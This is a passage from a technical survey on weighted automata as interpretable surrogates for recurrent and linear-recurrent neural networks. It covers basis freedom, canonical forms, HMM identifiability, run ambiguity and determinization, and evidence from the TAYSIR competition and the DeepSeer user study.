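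A network that runs fast isn't necessarily easy to understand, but the result suggests that some nonlinear networks perform computations that have no comparable shortcut. Linearity can also hurt performance. When Merrill and colleagues trained models to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, the nonlinear RNN stayed almost perfect on graphs larger than those in training, while the linear ones got much worse.

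### Recent recurrent layers as weighted automata

According to Merrill and colleagues, models that combine attention with linear recurrences are now widely used, and they cite the Kimi and Qwen families as examples. Siems and colleagues write the general form of such a layer as

new H = A(x) · H + B(x)

The state H is a matrix with n rows, A(x) is an n-by-n transition matrix, and B(x) writes new information into the state. The layer computes A(x) and B(x) from its current input x.

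One such layer is exactly a WA under three conditions. Its input must depend only on the current token, as in the first layer of a network. Nothing may rescale the state between steps, and the output must be linear in the state. An extra state that always holds 1, like the first state of the letter counter, can supply the added term B(x). If the output weights depend on the current token, one more state can hold the output. The columns of H don't affect one another, so each number the layer outputs has its own WA with n + 2 states, or 66 when H is 64-by-64.

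The main designs differ in which transition matrices they allow.

| Layer | Transition matrix | Arrows between the automaton's states |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear RNN | any | any |
| Mamba | diagonal, with positive entries | only loops, apart from arrows out of the constant state |
| Permutation-diagonal | at most one non-zero entry per column | at most one per state and symbol, apart from arrows out of the constant state |
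| DeltaNet | identity minus a multiple of k · kᵀ | often between most pairs of states |

The bilinear RNN of Ebrahimi and Memisevic is the same model as the linear 2-RNN. Diagonal layers are much easier to read. Without the added term, a diagonal layer's output is a sum of n products with one factor per symbol, so the order of the symbols makes no difference. But this simplicity severely limits what the layer can do. Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained networks to simulate random ten-state machines on strings of up to 10 symbols and tested them on strings of 500. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the full bilinear network, whose tensor has 16.8 million weights, scored 1.00, a version whose matrices consist of separate 8-by-8 blocks scored 0.41, and a diagonal version scored 0.00.

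Permutation-diagonal layers have the sparsity pattern of a deterministic automaton. If such a layer starts in one state and has no added term, this sparsity gives each string a single run, as in the PDFAs of Weiss and colleagues. Having a single run per string is what makes deterministic automata easy to follow. Merrill and colleagues prove that one permutation-diagonal layer can recognize any language that consists of the strings to which some deterministic WA gives a positive value.

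A DeltaNet head in the first layer is a WA if it meets the conditions above, but many WAs, such as the letter counter, are not DeltaNet heads. Whenever a head that meets these conditions reads an a, it moves the part of its state along k towards a fixed target, so its output after m a's has the form c + d · (1 − β)ᵐ. With β between 0 and 2, this output stays bounded, so it can't go up by 1 with each a. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) makes the more general point that one linear layer can recognize any regular language (any language that a finite automaton accepts), but the matrices it needs may not have the form that current designs allow.

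More layers solve this problem. Merrill and colleagues prove that four layers of DeltaNet, or of the related RWKV-7, can compute any WA. The first three layers rewrite the WA's matrices as products of matrices that each architecture allows, and the fourth multiplies them. However, a four-layer DeltaNet need not be a WA.

### Stacking, normalization and nonlinear readouts

A stack of linear layers can still be equivalent to a single WA. Mohri proves this for stacks in which each automaton's state feeds linearly into the next, and the number of states in the single WA is the sum of theirs. In a deep DeltaNet, however, the output of one layer helps determine the transition matrix of the next, so the network multiplies one state by another. Mohri argues, without fully proving it, that a single WA would then need a state for every pair of states, one from each automaton. For two 64-state automata,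 that means 4,096 states instead of 128.

Stacking two layers can even produce a function that no WA of any size computes, although each layer is linear in its own state. Suppose the first layer counts a's, and the second holds a single number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by the current count at every step. After m a's, the second layer holds m!. The values of a WA grow at most exponentially with input length, and m! grows faster.

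The head that Siems and colleagues found in layer 12 therefore has no fixed matrix for each token. An analyst can write down the matrices it used on a particular text and multiply them, but the same token may get a different matrix in another text. Linearity thus gives a local explanation of such a head, but not the global one a WA would provide.

The lack of normalization causes a different problem. Suppose a program repeatedly swaps two variables with probability one half and then prints one of them, which reveals that no swap took place. In each round, the correct belief about their order goes from certain to 50–50 and back. A WA can track this with two states, but it never divides by the sum of the weights, so its total weight halves each round. After 150 rounds the weight is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Siems and colleagues identify this decay as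 a reason linear RNNs struggle to track uncertain states. Dividing by the sum at every step would prevent the decay but make the update nonlinear.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic offer a partial solution. Multiplying the state by a constant multiplies all later states by the same constant, but only if the update has no added term. In that case, one can rescale the state at any time, provided that only the ratios between outputs matter or that one records the scaling factors.

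A nonlinear readout can break the match even when the recurrence is a WA. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, consider the number of a's minus the number of b's, with negative results replaced by 0. A two-state WA computes the difference, and the replacement is a standard operation in neural networks. Part of the resulting Hankel matrix looks like this:

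| Prefix | Suffix b | Suffix bb | Suffix bbb |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| aaaa | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The triangle of zeros continues however far the table extends, so the rank is infinite and no WA computes the function. But the hidden state before the last step is the state vector of a two-state WA. A person can analyze that WA as usual, then account for the cutoff. In the single attention layer that Agarwal and colleagues study, a WA can also compute everything except the final division once the last symbol is fixed.

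## Whether states and weights have a fixed meaning

The function a weighted automaton (WA) computes does not determine its states or weights, because infinitely many WAs with the same number of states but different weights assign the same value to every string. States and weights therefore have no fixed meaning in WAs in general, but under certain conditions they do in deterministic automata and HMMs.

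### Changing the basis

Take any invertible n-by-n matrix P (unrelated to the table P in spectral extraction) and make three replacements:

- the initial vector α becomes α · P
- each symbol's matrix A_σ becomes P⁻¹ · A_σ · P
- the final vector β becomes P⁻¹ · β

On the string "ab", the new automaton computes

(α · P) · (P⁻¹ · A_a · P) · (P⁻¹ · A_b · P) · (P⁻¹ · β) = α · A_a · A_b · β

Each P cancels with the P⁻¹ next to it. This happens for strings of any length, so every output stays the same. This is a change of basis, which describes the same vectors using different axes.

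For the letter counter, let P have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Then P⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

| | Original counter | After the change of basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vector | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| A_a | rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) | rows (2, 1) and (−1, 0) |
| A_b | identity | identity |
| Final vector | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| State vector and value, empty string | (1, 0), value 0 | (2, 1), value −2 + 2 = 0 |
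| State vector and value, "a" | (1, 1), value 1 | (3, 2), value −3 + 4 = 1 |
| State vector and value, "aa" | (1, 2), value 2 | (4, 3), value −4 + 6 = 2 |

After k a's, the new state vector is (k + 2, k + 1), so the value is −(k + 2) + 2(k + 1) = k.

The new graph no longer looks like a counter. In the original, each run corresponds to one a, so "aa" has two runs of weight 1. In the new graph, both states are initial and final, state 1 has a loop of weight 2 on a, and an arrow of weight −1 goes from state 2 back to state 1. The new automaton has five runs on "aa", with weights −8, 8, 2, 2 and −2. The weights still add up to 2, but none of the runs corresponds to a particular a.

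### How much freedom there is

Two smallest WAs for the same function can differ only by a change of basis. *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization* (Balle, Panangaden and Precup, 2017) takes this theorem from a 2011 textbook by Berstel and Reutenauer. If the state vectors of a smallest WA are listed in a table with one row per prefix, then by the rank theorem the table's n columns form a basis for the space spanned by the columns of the Hankel matrix. A second smallest WA gives another basis for the same space, so its table is the first one multiplied by some invertible matrix P. The same P then relates the two automata's initial vectors, final vectors and symbol matrices.

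P has n² entries and a WA with k symbols has kn² + 2n numbers, so the function in effect determines only (k − 1)n² + 2n of them. For the letter counter, four of the twelve numbers are a matter of choice. This freedom has existed since the model was introduced. *Orbit-Finite-Dimensional Vector Spaces and Weighted Register Automata* (2021) explains that Schützenberger's original procedure gets a minimal automaton by "choosing some basis" for a vector space.

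Linear 2-RNNs have the same freedom, as Rabusseau and colleagues point out, so their hidden units have no fixed meaning either. An Elman network has much less freedom because tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so mixing the coordinates before applying it usually gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. The order makes no difference only if the mixing just reorders the hidden units or flips their signs. With respect to changes of basis, the coordinates of a WA are therefore less meaningful than those of the nonlinear network it is supposed to explain.

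### Names, single weights and minus signs

Suppose two analysts each extract a different version of the letter counter from the same network. The first calls state 1 "always 1" and state 2 "the count". The second sees both states go up with every a, and might call them "the count plus two" and "the count plus one". Each description is correct for its own automaton, but neither analyst has learned what "state 1" is in the network, because the network's function doesn't single out either set of states.

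Individual weights have no fixed meaning either. If we keep the original initial and final vectors and let A_a have rows (1 + t, 1) and (−t², 1 − t), the automaton counts a's correctly for every real number t. The loop on state 1 can therefore have weight 1, 100 or −3, and explaining that weight means explaining the choice of t. With t = −1, this is the automaton that query learning builds from the rows for the empty prefix and for a.

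Changes of basis also explain many of the negative weights in extracted automata. Take the letter counter's small Hankel block, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 2), and apply spectral extraction, splitting the singular values evenly between the two factors. The result is

initial vector = (0.59, 0.59)

final vector = (0.59, −0.59)

A_a = rows (1.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.29)

The count is never negative, and the original automaton has no negative weights. The minus signs come from the singular value decomposition. For a table without negative entries, the first singular vector can normally be chosen to have all positive entries. The other singular vectors are orthogonal to it, so they must have both positive and negative entries.

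The weights also depend on which strings the researcher queried. If we add "aa" to the prefixes and suffixes, the loop weights change from 1.71 and 0.29 to 1.39 and 0.61, although the function is the same.

A negative transition weight may come only from the choice of basis, but no change of basis can remove a negative value on a whole string. Ayache and colleagues attribute these negative values to a Hankel block that is incomplete or noisy, or to a Hankel matrix of infinite rank, and add that their size has no meaning. A negative probability for a string is therefore an error in the approximation. Some negative weights are unavoidable even if every string's value is correct, as in the three-state WA with the 53.13-degree rotation.

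### A canonical form

One reply is to agree on a standard basis. Balle, Panangaden and Precup proposed the singular value automaton (SVA) in *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (2015). The SVA comes from the singular value decomposition of the whole infinite Hankel matrix, so it doesn't depend on a choice of strings.

The singular value automaton (SVA) can be computed from any smallest weighted automaton for the function, using two n-by-n tables called Gramians, where n is the number of states. Each entry in the first Gramian is for a pair of states, and is the product of their two entries in the state vector, summed over all prefixes. The second Gramian is computed the same way from the suffix vectors, A_v · β. The SVA is the version of the automaton in which both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix, with the singular values in descending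 order.

In 2017 Balle and colleagues proved that a function has an SVA exactly when a WA can compute it and the sum of its squared values over all strings is finite. If a WA computes a probability distribution over finite strings, that distribution meets both conditions. The letter counter fails the second because its values keep growing.

A discounted counter, whose value is the number of a's divided by 2 for every letter in the string, does have an SVA. Written in the obvious way, it has the letter counter's initial and final vectors and half of each of its matrices. Both Gramians then have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the singular values are 3 and 1. The SVA is

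initial vector = (0.71, 0.71)

final vector = (0.71, −0.71)

A_a = rows (0.75, −0.25) and (0.25, 0.25)

A_b = half the identity

In the canonical form, the state vector after k a's is proportional to (1 + k, 1 − k). In the obvious version, it is proportional to (1, k), which is much easier to interpret.

The SVA is unique only if the singular values are all different, and even then only up to signs. The transition weights can change sign, as well as the initial and final weights. In the example, reversing the sign of state 2 moves the minus sign in A_a from the arrow 1 → 2 to the arrow 2 → 1. Balle and colleagues are therefore not quite right when they write that the transition weights are uniquely defined and that only the initial and final weights can change sign.

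Uniqueness has one practical benefit. The SVA sorts its states by singular value, so a user knows which to drop first to get a smaller automaton, and Balle and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting error. But the ranking doesn't explain what any state represents. When two singular values are almost equal, a small change in the function can turn the two states into quite different mixtures of each other, so two training runs of the same network could produce SVAs whose states don't match.

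### Choosing a basis for its meaning

Using strings to choose the basis can make an automaton easier to read. *Bideterministic Weighted Automata* (2023) describes a minimization method that finds, in polynomial time, a set of prefixes whose state vectors form a basis. Each state can then be named after a prefix. For the letter counter, the empty prefix and "a" give the automaton from query learning. Its weights 2 and −1 mean that the row for "aa" is twice the row for "a" minus the row for the empty prefix, which anyone can check by querying the network.

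States can also be named after what may come next. *Predictive State Representations* (2012) describes "interpretable" models that divide all possible continuations of some fixed length into groups, one per state. Each entry of the normalized state vector is the probability that the next symbols belong to that group. The paper proves that this requires no extra states, so even a process that no finite HMM can generate has a state vector made of probabilities. The transition weights can still be negative.

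This is probably the best a general WA can offer as a surrogate, because each coordinate is a prediction that researchers can compare with the network's own. The coordinates' meaning still depends on which strings or groups the researcher chose, so these have to be reported with the diagram. The meaning also concerns only outputs, so it doesn't identify anything inside the network.

### Deterministic automata

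A deterministic WA has far less freedom because it is in only one state at a time. If it reaches state q with accumulated weight w after reading a prefix u, its values on all continuations of u are w times the *future* of q, which *Morphisms and minimisation of weighted automata* (2021) defines as the function computed when q is the only initial state and has weight 1. Two prefixes that lead to the same state therefore have Hankel rows that are multiples of each other. The converse also holds in the smallest deterministic WA, since otherwise one could merge two states. Each of its states corresponds to one family of proportional rows, and the function determines the families and the arrows between them.

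This argument has three conditions:

- Some deterministic WA computes the function, which rules out the letter counter.
- Every state lies on some run of non-zero weight.
- A rule sets the scale of each state, because doubling a state's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes nothing.

PDFAs satisfy the last condition, since the probabilities at each state must sum to 1. Any two smallest PDFAs for the same distribution over strings therefore differ only in the names of their states. But a deterministic automaton may need more states. For example, if the value of a string of n a's is cos(n · 45°), a WA needs two states and a deterministic WA needs four.

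Uniqueness is useful here because each state stands for the set of prefixes after which the model behaves the same way, so "the automaton is in state 3" is either true or false. A reader can say what every state means in the nine-state cycle that Weiss and colleagues recovered. Each state also has a definite meaning in their automata with almost 5,000 states, but there are too many for anyone to learn them all.

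The uniqueness applies to the automaton's function, not the network's. The tolerance setting determines which prefixes share a state, so an analyst's interpretation of a PDFA extracted from an RNN partly reflects that setting.

### Hidden Markov models

In an HMM, each hidden state has its own emission probabilities, and this usually rules out every change of basis except renaming the states. Recall that A_σ = T · Diag(O[:,σ]), where T holds the transition probabilities and O the emission probabilities. The symbol matrices add up to T, because each state's emission probabilities sum to 1. If T is invertible, then

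T⁻¹ · A_σ = Diag(O[:,σ])

After a change of basis, the same calculation gives P⁻¹ · Diag(O[:,σ]) · P. The eigenvalues of this matrix are still the probabilities with which the hidden states emit σ, even though the matrix may look meaningless.

We can disguise the two-state HMM from earlier, whose states emit a with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, using the P we applied to the letter counter. The new A_a has rows (1.12, 0.48) and (−0.78, −0.22), and the two symbol matrices add up to a matrix with rows (0.8, 0) and (0.3, 1). Multiplying the inverse of this sum by the new A_a gives a matrix with rows (1.4, 0.6) and (−1.2, −0.4). Its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, the two emission probabilities we started with. If we also require all the final weights to be 1, we can recover P from the eigenvectors, except for the order of the states.

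Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, use eigenvalues in a similar way to recover an HMM from the frequencies of pairs and triples of symbols. They require T and O to have full rank so that, among other things, no state's emission probabilities are a mixture of the other states'. They note that pairs alone are not enough in general, even for very simple models.

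*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) proves that, for almost all HMMs, the distribution over strings determines the parameters up to the names of the states. The exceptions have measure zero, so randomly drawn parameters would be among them with probability 0. Petrie had proved the basic result about 40 years earlier. With 26 symbols and up to 26 hidden states, the probabilities of all three-symbol strings are enough to identify the HMM. With two symbols and ten hidden states, the 2009 theorem requires strings of 19 symbols. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) gives a similar result without assuming a particular form for the emission distributions.

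It is easy to construct HMMs that have different emission probabilities but generate the same distribution. Suppose an HMM has two states and chooses between them with equal probability at every step, including the first. If the states emit a with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and otherwise emit b, the output symbols are independent and a and b are equally likely. The same is true if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A reader of the first HMM would find an "a-state" and a "b-state", even though the data have no structure.

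Exceptions like this have measure zero, but they matter for surrogates because they include HMMs with more states than the data require. Allman and colleagues assume that the number of hidden states is known. Researchers who distill an HMM from a language model choose that number themselves, and the language model may not be equivalent to an HMM of any size. The theorem then guarantees at most that no other HMM of the same size has exactly the same distribution as the finished one, so a second training run may find different states.

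Recovering the states from data can also be unstable. In *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008) learn an HMM only up to a change of basis, and they stress that the resulting states are "not in fact probability distributions over hidden states". They describe an extra step that recovers the transition matrix T and the observation matrix O, but leave it out of their algorithm because they believe it is generally unstable.

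Requiring non-negative weights does not make an automaton's states and weights unique. In a probabilistic automaton, emission probabilities can depend on the arrow as well as the state. The two-state HMM can be treated as such an automaton and its basis changed with a matrix P whose rows are (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9). All the weights stay positive, the probabilities at each state still sum to 1, and every string keeps its probability, but the probability of being in state 1 after "aab" changes from 56 to 60 percent. A reader can rely on that number only if the surrogate is a strict HMM, where emission probabilities depend only on the state.

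When the conditions hold, each state has a list of symbols it tends to emit, which people can use to name it. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, for example, matched states to comments or punctuation. The belief-state experiments on transformers need more careful interpretation, because a linear probe can find the beliefs whatever basis the network uses. The labels on the triangle's corners came from the HMM that the researchers supplied.

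### What survives a change of basis

Some properties are the same in every smallest WA for a function, and an analyst can safely attribute these to the function itself.

| Same in every basis | Can change with the basis |
|---|---|
| The number of states | The weight of a particular arrow |
| The eigenvalues of each symbol's matrix | The signs of the weights |
| Whether swapping two neighboring symbols ever matters | Which arrows are missing |
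| Whether reading a symbol can erase information | The number of runs with non-zero weight |
| The singular values of the Hankel matrix | The distances between state vectors |

*Towards an Approximation Theory of Observable Operator Models* (2024) bases its theory on a definition of the model that doesn't use coordinates. States are combinations of probability distributions over possible futures, and each symbol is a linear map from states to states. Choosing a different basis changes the matrix that represents the map, but not the map itself.

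Properties like these can be enough to explain an automaton. In the disguised letter counter, A_b is the identity in every basis, so b has no effect. Subtracting the identity from A_a leaves a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose square is zero, so each a adds the same amount to the output. Since the empty string has value 0 and "a" has value 1, the automaton counts a's. An analyst can prove this from the weights without deciding what either state means. The eigenvalue of −1 that led Siems and colleagues to the state-tracking head in DeltaNet is also independent of the basis.

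Eigenvalues can be misleading when the weights are only approximate. Both eigenvalues of the letter counter's A_a are 1. If an extraction error changes the 0 in its second row to −0.0001, they become 1 ± 0.01i, a shift 100 times as large as the error. Taken literally, the new eigenvalues describe a slow oscillation with a period of about 628 a's, although the true count never oscillates.

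## Whether a person can follow the computation

A person can follow a deterministic automaton through a string by noting one state per symbol. To follow a general weighted automaton (WA), they have to list either its runs or its state vectors. Each run is easy to understand, but there are usually far too many to read. Listing the state vectors gives a short trace that is about as hard to follow as the hidden states of a small recurrent network.

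### Following runs or state vectors

A WA with s states has at most s^(n+1) runs on a string of n symbols, a bound given by Jecker, Mazowiecki and Purser (2023) in *Determinisation and Unambiguisation of Polynomially-Ambiguous Rational Weighted Automata*. A dense WA, in which no weight is zero, reaches this bound. A dense WA with five states has 5¹¹ = 48,828,125 runs on a string of ten symbols, which would take a person about a year and a half to read at one run per second.

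In an HMM, a few heavy runs sometimes explain most of the value. With negative weights, a reader may learn very little from even the heaviest run. For example, the disguised letter counter from the previous section, whose matrix for a has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 0), has 233 runs on ten a's. The positive runs add up to 12,676 and the negative ones to −12,666, which leaves the correct value of 10. The original counter has ten runs on this string, each of weight 1.

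Jecker and colleagues show that one can rewrite any WA in polynomial time so that only the initial or the final weights, not those on the arrows, can be negative. This makes each run easier to read, but the large totals still have to cancel at one end.

Updating a state vector after each symbol avoids the explosion in the number of paths. For the dense five-state WA, a ten-symbol string takes 255 multiplications, and a reader who leaves those to a computer has 11 vectors of five numbers to look at. An Elman network with five hidden units produces a trace of the same size, and its computation differs only by adding a tanh step. A change of basis can also alter all 55 numbers in the WA's trace without affecting the output.

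Linearity allows the useful compromise of grouping runs by the state they pass through at a chosen position. Each group's total weight is that state's entry in the state vector, multiplied by the value the WA would give the rest of the string if it started in that state with weight 1. Halfway through ten a's, the original letter counter's groups contribute 5 for the a's still to come and 5 for those already counted, which explains the output well. For the disguised counter, the same calculation gives 28 and −18, which also sum to 10 but are not counts of a's.

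### Automata with few runs

The number of runs per string is called the automaton's ambiguity. Jecker and colleagues distinguish five classes:

| Class | Runs on a string of length n | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | at most one, which the reader can follow symbol by symbol | a PDFA |
| Unambiguous | at most one, but the reader may need the whole string to find it | the four-state WA below |
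| Finitely ambiguous | at most some fixed number | a two-state WA for 2ⁿ + 3ⁿ |
| Polynomially ambiguous | at most a polynomial in n | the letter counter, with up to n runs |
| Exponentially ambiguous | more than any polynomial allows | a dense WA with two or more states |

Each class includes the ones above it, except that the last consists of everything left over.

An example from the same paper shows the difference between the first two classes. The function maps a string of n a's to 2^(n/2) if n is even and to 1 if n is odd. A WA can compute it with two separate loops of two states each. The first loop doubles the weight every two letters and accepts only even lengths, while the second leaves the weight at 1 and accepts only odd lengths. Every string has exactly one accepting run, but someone reading from left to right can't tell which loop that run is in until the string ends.

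No deterministic weighted automaton computes this function. After an even number n of a's, the value is 2^(n/2) if the string ends there and 1 if it has one more a. In a deterministic automaton, the current state fixes the ratio of those two values. The ratio is different for every even n, so the automaton would need infinitely many states.

A program can check in polynomial time whether a given WA is finitely or polynomially ambiguous. High ambiguity may only reflect the choice of weights, though. The disguised letter counter is exponentially ambiguous, with 28,657 runs on twenty a's, whereas the original has 20. A reader therefore needs to know whether some equivalent automaton has few runs.

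### When a deterministic equivalent exists

This question was open for rational weights until Bell and Smertnig (2022), in *Computing the linear hull*, proved that a program can decide whether a WA has a deterministic equivalent and whether it has an unambiguous one. The program can also construct either one if it exists. Their method starts from a smallest WA and finds the smallest finite collection of lines, planes and higher-dimensional spaces through the origin that contains every reachable state vector. A deterministic equivalent exists exactly when lines are enough, and each line then becomes a state.

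The letter counter fails this test. Its state vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on, each on a different line, so only the whole plane contains them all. It also has no unambiguous equivalent. An unambiguous WA outputs products of its weights, so if the weights are integers, only finitely many primes can divide its outputs, but the letter counter outputs every whole number. Bell and Smertnig showed in 2021 that this condition on primes is also sufficient, which confirmed a conjecture from 1979.

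*Factoring through monomial representations* (Puch and Smertnig, 2024) extended this approach to finite and polynomial ambiguity for WAs whose symbol matrices are all invertible. A program can decide these cases too. An analyst can therefore use the theory to find out how few runs per string are possible for many functions.

However, the algorithms may be too slow to use. Bell and Smertnig gave no limit on running time. *Minimizing Cost Register Automata over a Field* (Benalioua, Lhote and Reynier, 2024) later proved a doubly exponential limit for a more general problem. For polynomially ambiguous WAs, Jecker and colleagues' algorithm uses only polynomial memory, but it decides whether an equivalent deterministic automaton exists without producing one. Their proof also gives a way to build the automaton, but its size can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. They leave open whether it has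 to be so large.

Some WAs have only very large deterministic equivalents. Bell and Smertnig describe WAs with d states and two symbols whose matrices only reorder the entries of the state vector and flip their signs. Starting from (1, 2, …, d), these operations can produce every ordering of the entries with every pattern of signs. A deterministic automaton needs one state for each resulting vector, counting a vector and its negative as one. It therefore needs 2^(d−1) · d! states, which is 1,920 for d = 5 and about 1.86 billion for d = 10.

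A person could not read the larger automaton but would not need to. If only one state of the original has a non-zero final weight, each string already has a single run. A reader can find that run by working backwards from the end of the string, because every column of the matrices has just one non-zero entry.

A more basic problem for surrogates is that these theorems concern exact equality, while extracted weights are approximate. The function cos(n · 45°) from the previous section needs only four states in a deterministic WA. If extraction returns an angle of 45.01°, the deterministic equivalent needs 18,000 states, and if the angle is not a rational number of degrees, no deterministic equivalent exists. An analyst would rather know whether some small deterministic automaton approximates the extracted WA. The tolerance in the method of Weiss and colleagues addresses that question more directly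 than determinizing a spectral WA would.

### Keeping the automaton small

A simpler remedy is to keep the rank low, as Ayache and colleagues recommend. They drew a five-state WA that imitates a network trained on PAutomaC problem 24, and its NDCG and perplexity ratio are both above 0.998. The best scores on that problem required 15 and 39 states, so in this case the small automaton imitates the network almost as well as the larger ones.

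Those scores are for the complete WA, but the drawing omits arrows with weights below 0.05 in absolute value. Ayache and colleagues don't report how many arrows are omitted or how well the automaton would score without them.

A threshold like this can remove the most important part of an automaton. In the letter counter, the arrow from state 1 to state 2 has weight 1, and state 2 has final weight 1. Changing these weights to 0.04 and 25, respectively, leaves the value of every string unchanged. But the drawing would show two unconnected states, and a reader would conclude that the automaton gives every string the value 0.

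Small weights also add up. In a probabilistic automaton with five states and ten symbols, each state can have 50 outgoing arrows whose weights sum to at most 1. If the weights are all equal, none exceeds 0.02, and a drawing that omits weights this small contains no arrows.

The obvious fix is to set the small weights to zero, test the resulting automaton against the network, and use it as the surrogate if it does well. The drawing would then show every transition. This could also make the computation much easier to follow than removing a state or two would. If each state has at most two arrows per symbol, a five-state WA has at most 5,120 runs on a ten-symbol string, compared with 48.8 million for the dense one.

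Problem 24 is also a favorable case. No WA with fewer than 12 states achieved the best NDCG on any of the 47 problems in the results table for the competition's test strings. Smaller automata may come close, as on problem 24, but a dense WA with 12 states has 743 billion runs on a string of ten symbols.

Fewer states don't always make an automaton clearer, even a deterministic one. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) studies finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks that play Atari games and perform control tasks. Earlier work had minimized such machines before analyzing them, but Danesh and colleagues argue that this can merge states with different meanings and obscure how the machine works. They instead simplify the unminimized machine in ways that preserve the network's key decision points.

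### How the TAYSIR competition measured simplicity

The number of states is an imperfect measure of simplicity, but the measures used in TAYSIR, the largest competition on extracting simple models, were worse. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that in spring 2023 seven teams submitted more than 700 surrogates for 21 networks, two of them transformers. Error counted for half of the score. The surrogate's memory use and processor time, each divided by the network's own, counted for a quarter each.

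Nobody judged whether the models were readable. The organizers could run the teams' packaged programs but not inspect the models inside them. Eyraud and colleagues do argue that a surrogate that saves computation is useful even if people can't fully understand it, and processor time is a reasonable measure of that saving.

Memory use mostly reflected the software around the model. A program that always gave the same answer used 120 megabytes, while Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) state in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* that a deterministic automaton with 1,000 states and ten symbols needs 37 kilobytes. On six of the 11 classification tasks, the leading entries made almost no errors, so memory use decided the ranking.

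The competition score barely depended on the size of an automaton. Muškardin and colleagues, who won, extracted an automaton with 7,708 states for the first classification task and one with eight states for the second, from networks of nearly the same size. A person could learn the eight-state automaton in minutes but could never learn the larger one. Yet memory and time together added 0.091 to their score on the first task and 0.089 on the second (lower scores are better).

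On the eighth task, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues found no useful automaton. They write in *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (2023) that longer extraction only made their models larger and less accurate, so they submitted one that outputs "false" for every input. It took second place and disagreed with the network on 33 percent of the test strings, the same error rate as the winning entry.

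The organizers provided a spectral WA as a baseline for the ten language-modeling tasks, and both leading teams beat it on all ten with deterministic machines, which have a single run per string. Muškardin and colleagues used 55 to 1,412 states, and Mayr and colleagues used 4 to 218. However, the organizers had excluded networks that their baselines imitated well, which biased the comparison against the WA. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that restricting a machine to a single run per string doesn't reduce accuracy.

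### Evidence from readers

The best evidence from people comes from *DeepSeer*, a tool that shows a recurrent network as a state diagram. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) grouped each network's hidden states into 40 clusters and labeled each cluster with the words and phrases that commonly lead to it. Each text follows a single path through the diagram. Users can see what the network would predict after each word and search for texts that follow similar paths.

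Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeer on 28 graduate students with some background in machine learning. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, which explains one prediction at a time by fitting a linear model near the input and scoring each word. Each participant worked with one of two networks, one that classified questions as sincere or insincere and one that classified news articles by topic. They had 30 minutes to explore the network and 10 minutes to explain five of its mistakes.

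| Result | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Insights into the network, all participants together | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five mistakes, per participant | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for a mistake, per participant | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed, per participant | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Mental demand, median rating out of 7 | 5 | 4 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and the two groups took about the same time. Some DeepSeer users explained the network's mistakes by following the path. One noticed that the word "football" first led the network to predict sports, but that "UK" then moved it to a state for world news, where it stayed. No LIME user gave such an explanation. Traceability is supposed to make these explanations possible, and it is impressive that users produced them after less than an hour with the tool.

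It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the automaton. DeepSeer also offered word-by-word predictions, which come directly from the network and don't need the state diagram. All 14 users found these predictions useful, with a median rating of 7 out of 7. Eleven found the diagram useful, with a median of 6, and four found it at least slightly overwhelming. Wang and colleagues suggest testing versions of the tool with some features removed, which would help settle this.

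The choice of LIME also favored DeepSeer on the first task, since LIME isn't designed to explain a network's overall behavior. Two of the researchers decided what counted as a correct explanation of a mistake, partly by inspecting the network's hidden states. That may have helped participants who had also been looking at states.

DeepSeer runs the network on the text and looks up the cluster of each hidden state. The path through the clusters is therefore the network's, so DeepSeer's users weren't following a surrogate's computation either. An automaton that chose its own next state could take a different path.

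Other researchers have described automata as readable without testing readers. In *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020) train small deterministic automata to classify sequences and call them interpretable, but leave a detailed study of how well the explanations work to another paper. Even a deterministic automaton that fits easily on a page can be hard to put into words. One of the paper's examples predicts whether someone walking through an office is going for coffee. Its rule, translated into English, is more than 40 words long and includes the instruction to "repeat the following zero or more times".

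There appears to be no study in which people read a weighted automaton with real-valued weights. The results for DeepSeer can't substitute for one, because its users never had to add up several runs or interpret a negative weight.

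## Which questions about a weighted automaton can be answered efficiently

A person who can't follow a weighted automaton (WA) may still learn what they need from a program that analyzes it. Programs can answer some questions quickly, such as whether two WAs compute the same function. For others, such as whether a WA gives any string a value above 0.9, no program can give the right answer for every WA.

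### Complexity as a measure of interpretability

One way to give "more interpretable" a precise meaning is to compare how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about different models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a stated question, if the question is in a lower complexity class for the first. Four levels of difficulty matter for WAs:

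- A question is in P, or tractable, if some algorithm always answers it in time polynomial in the size of the input.
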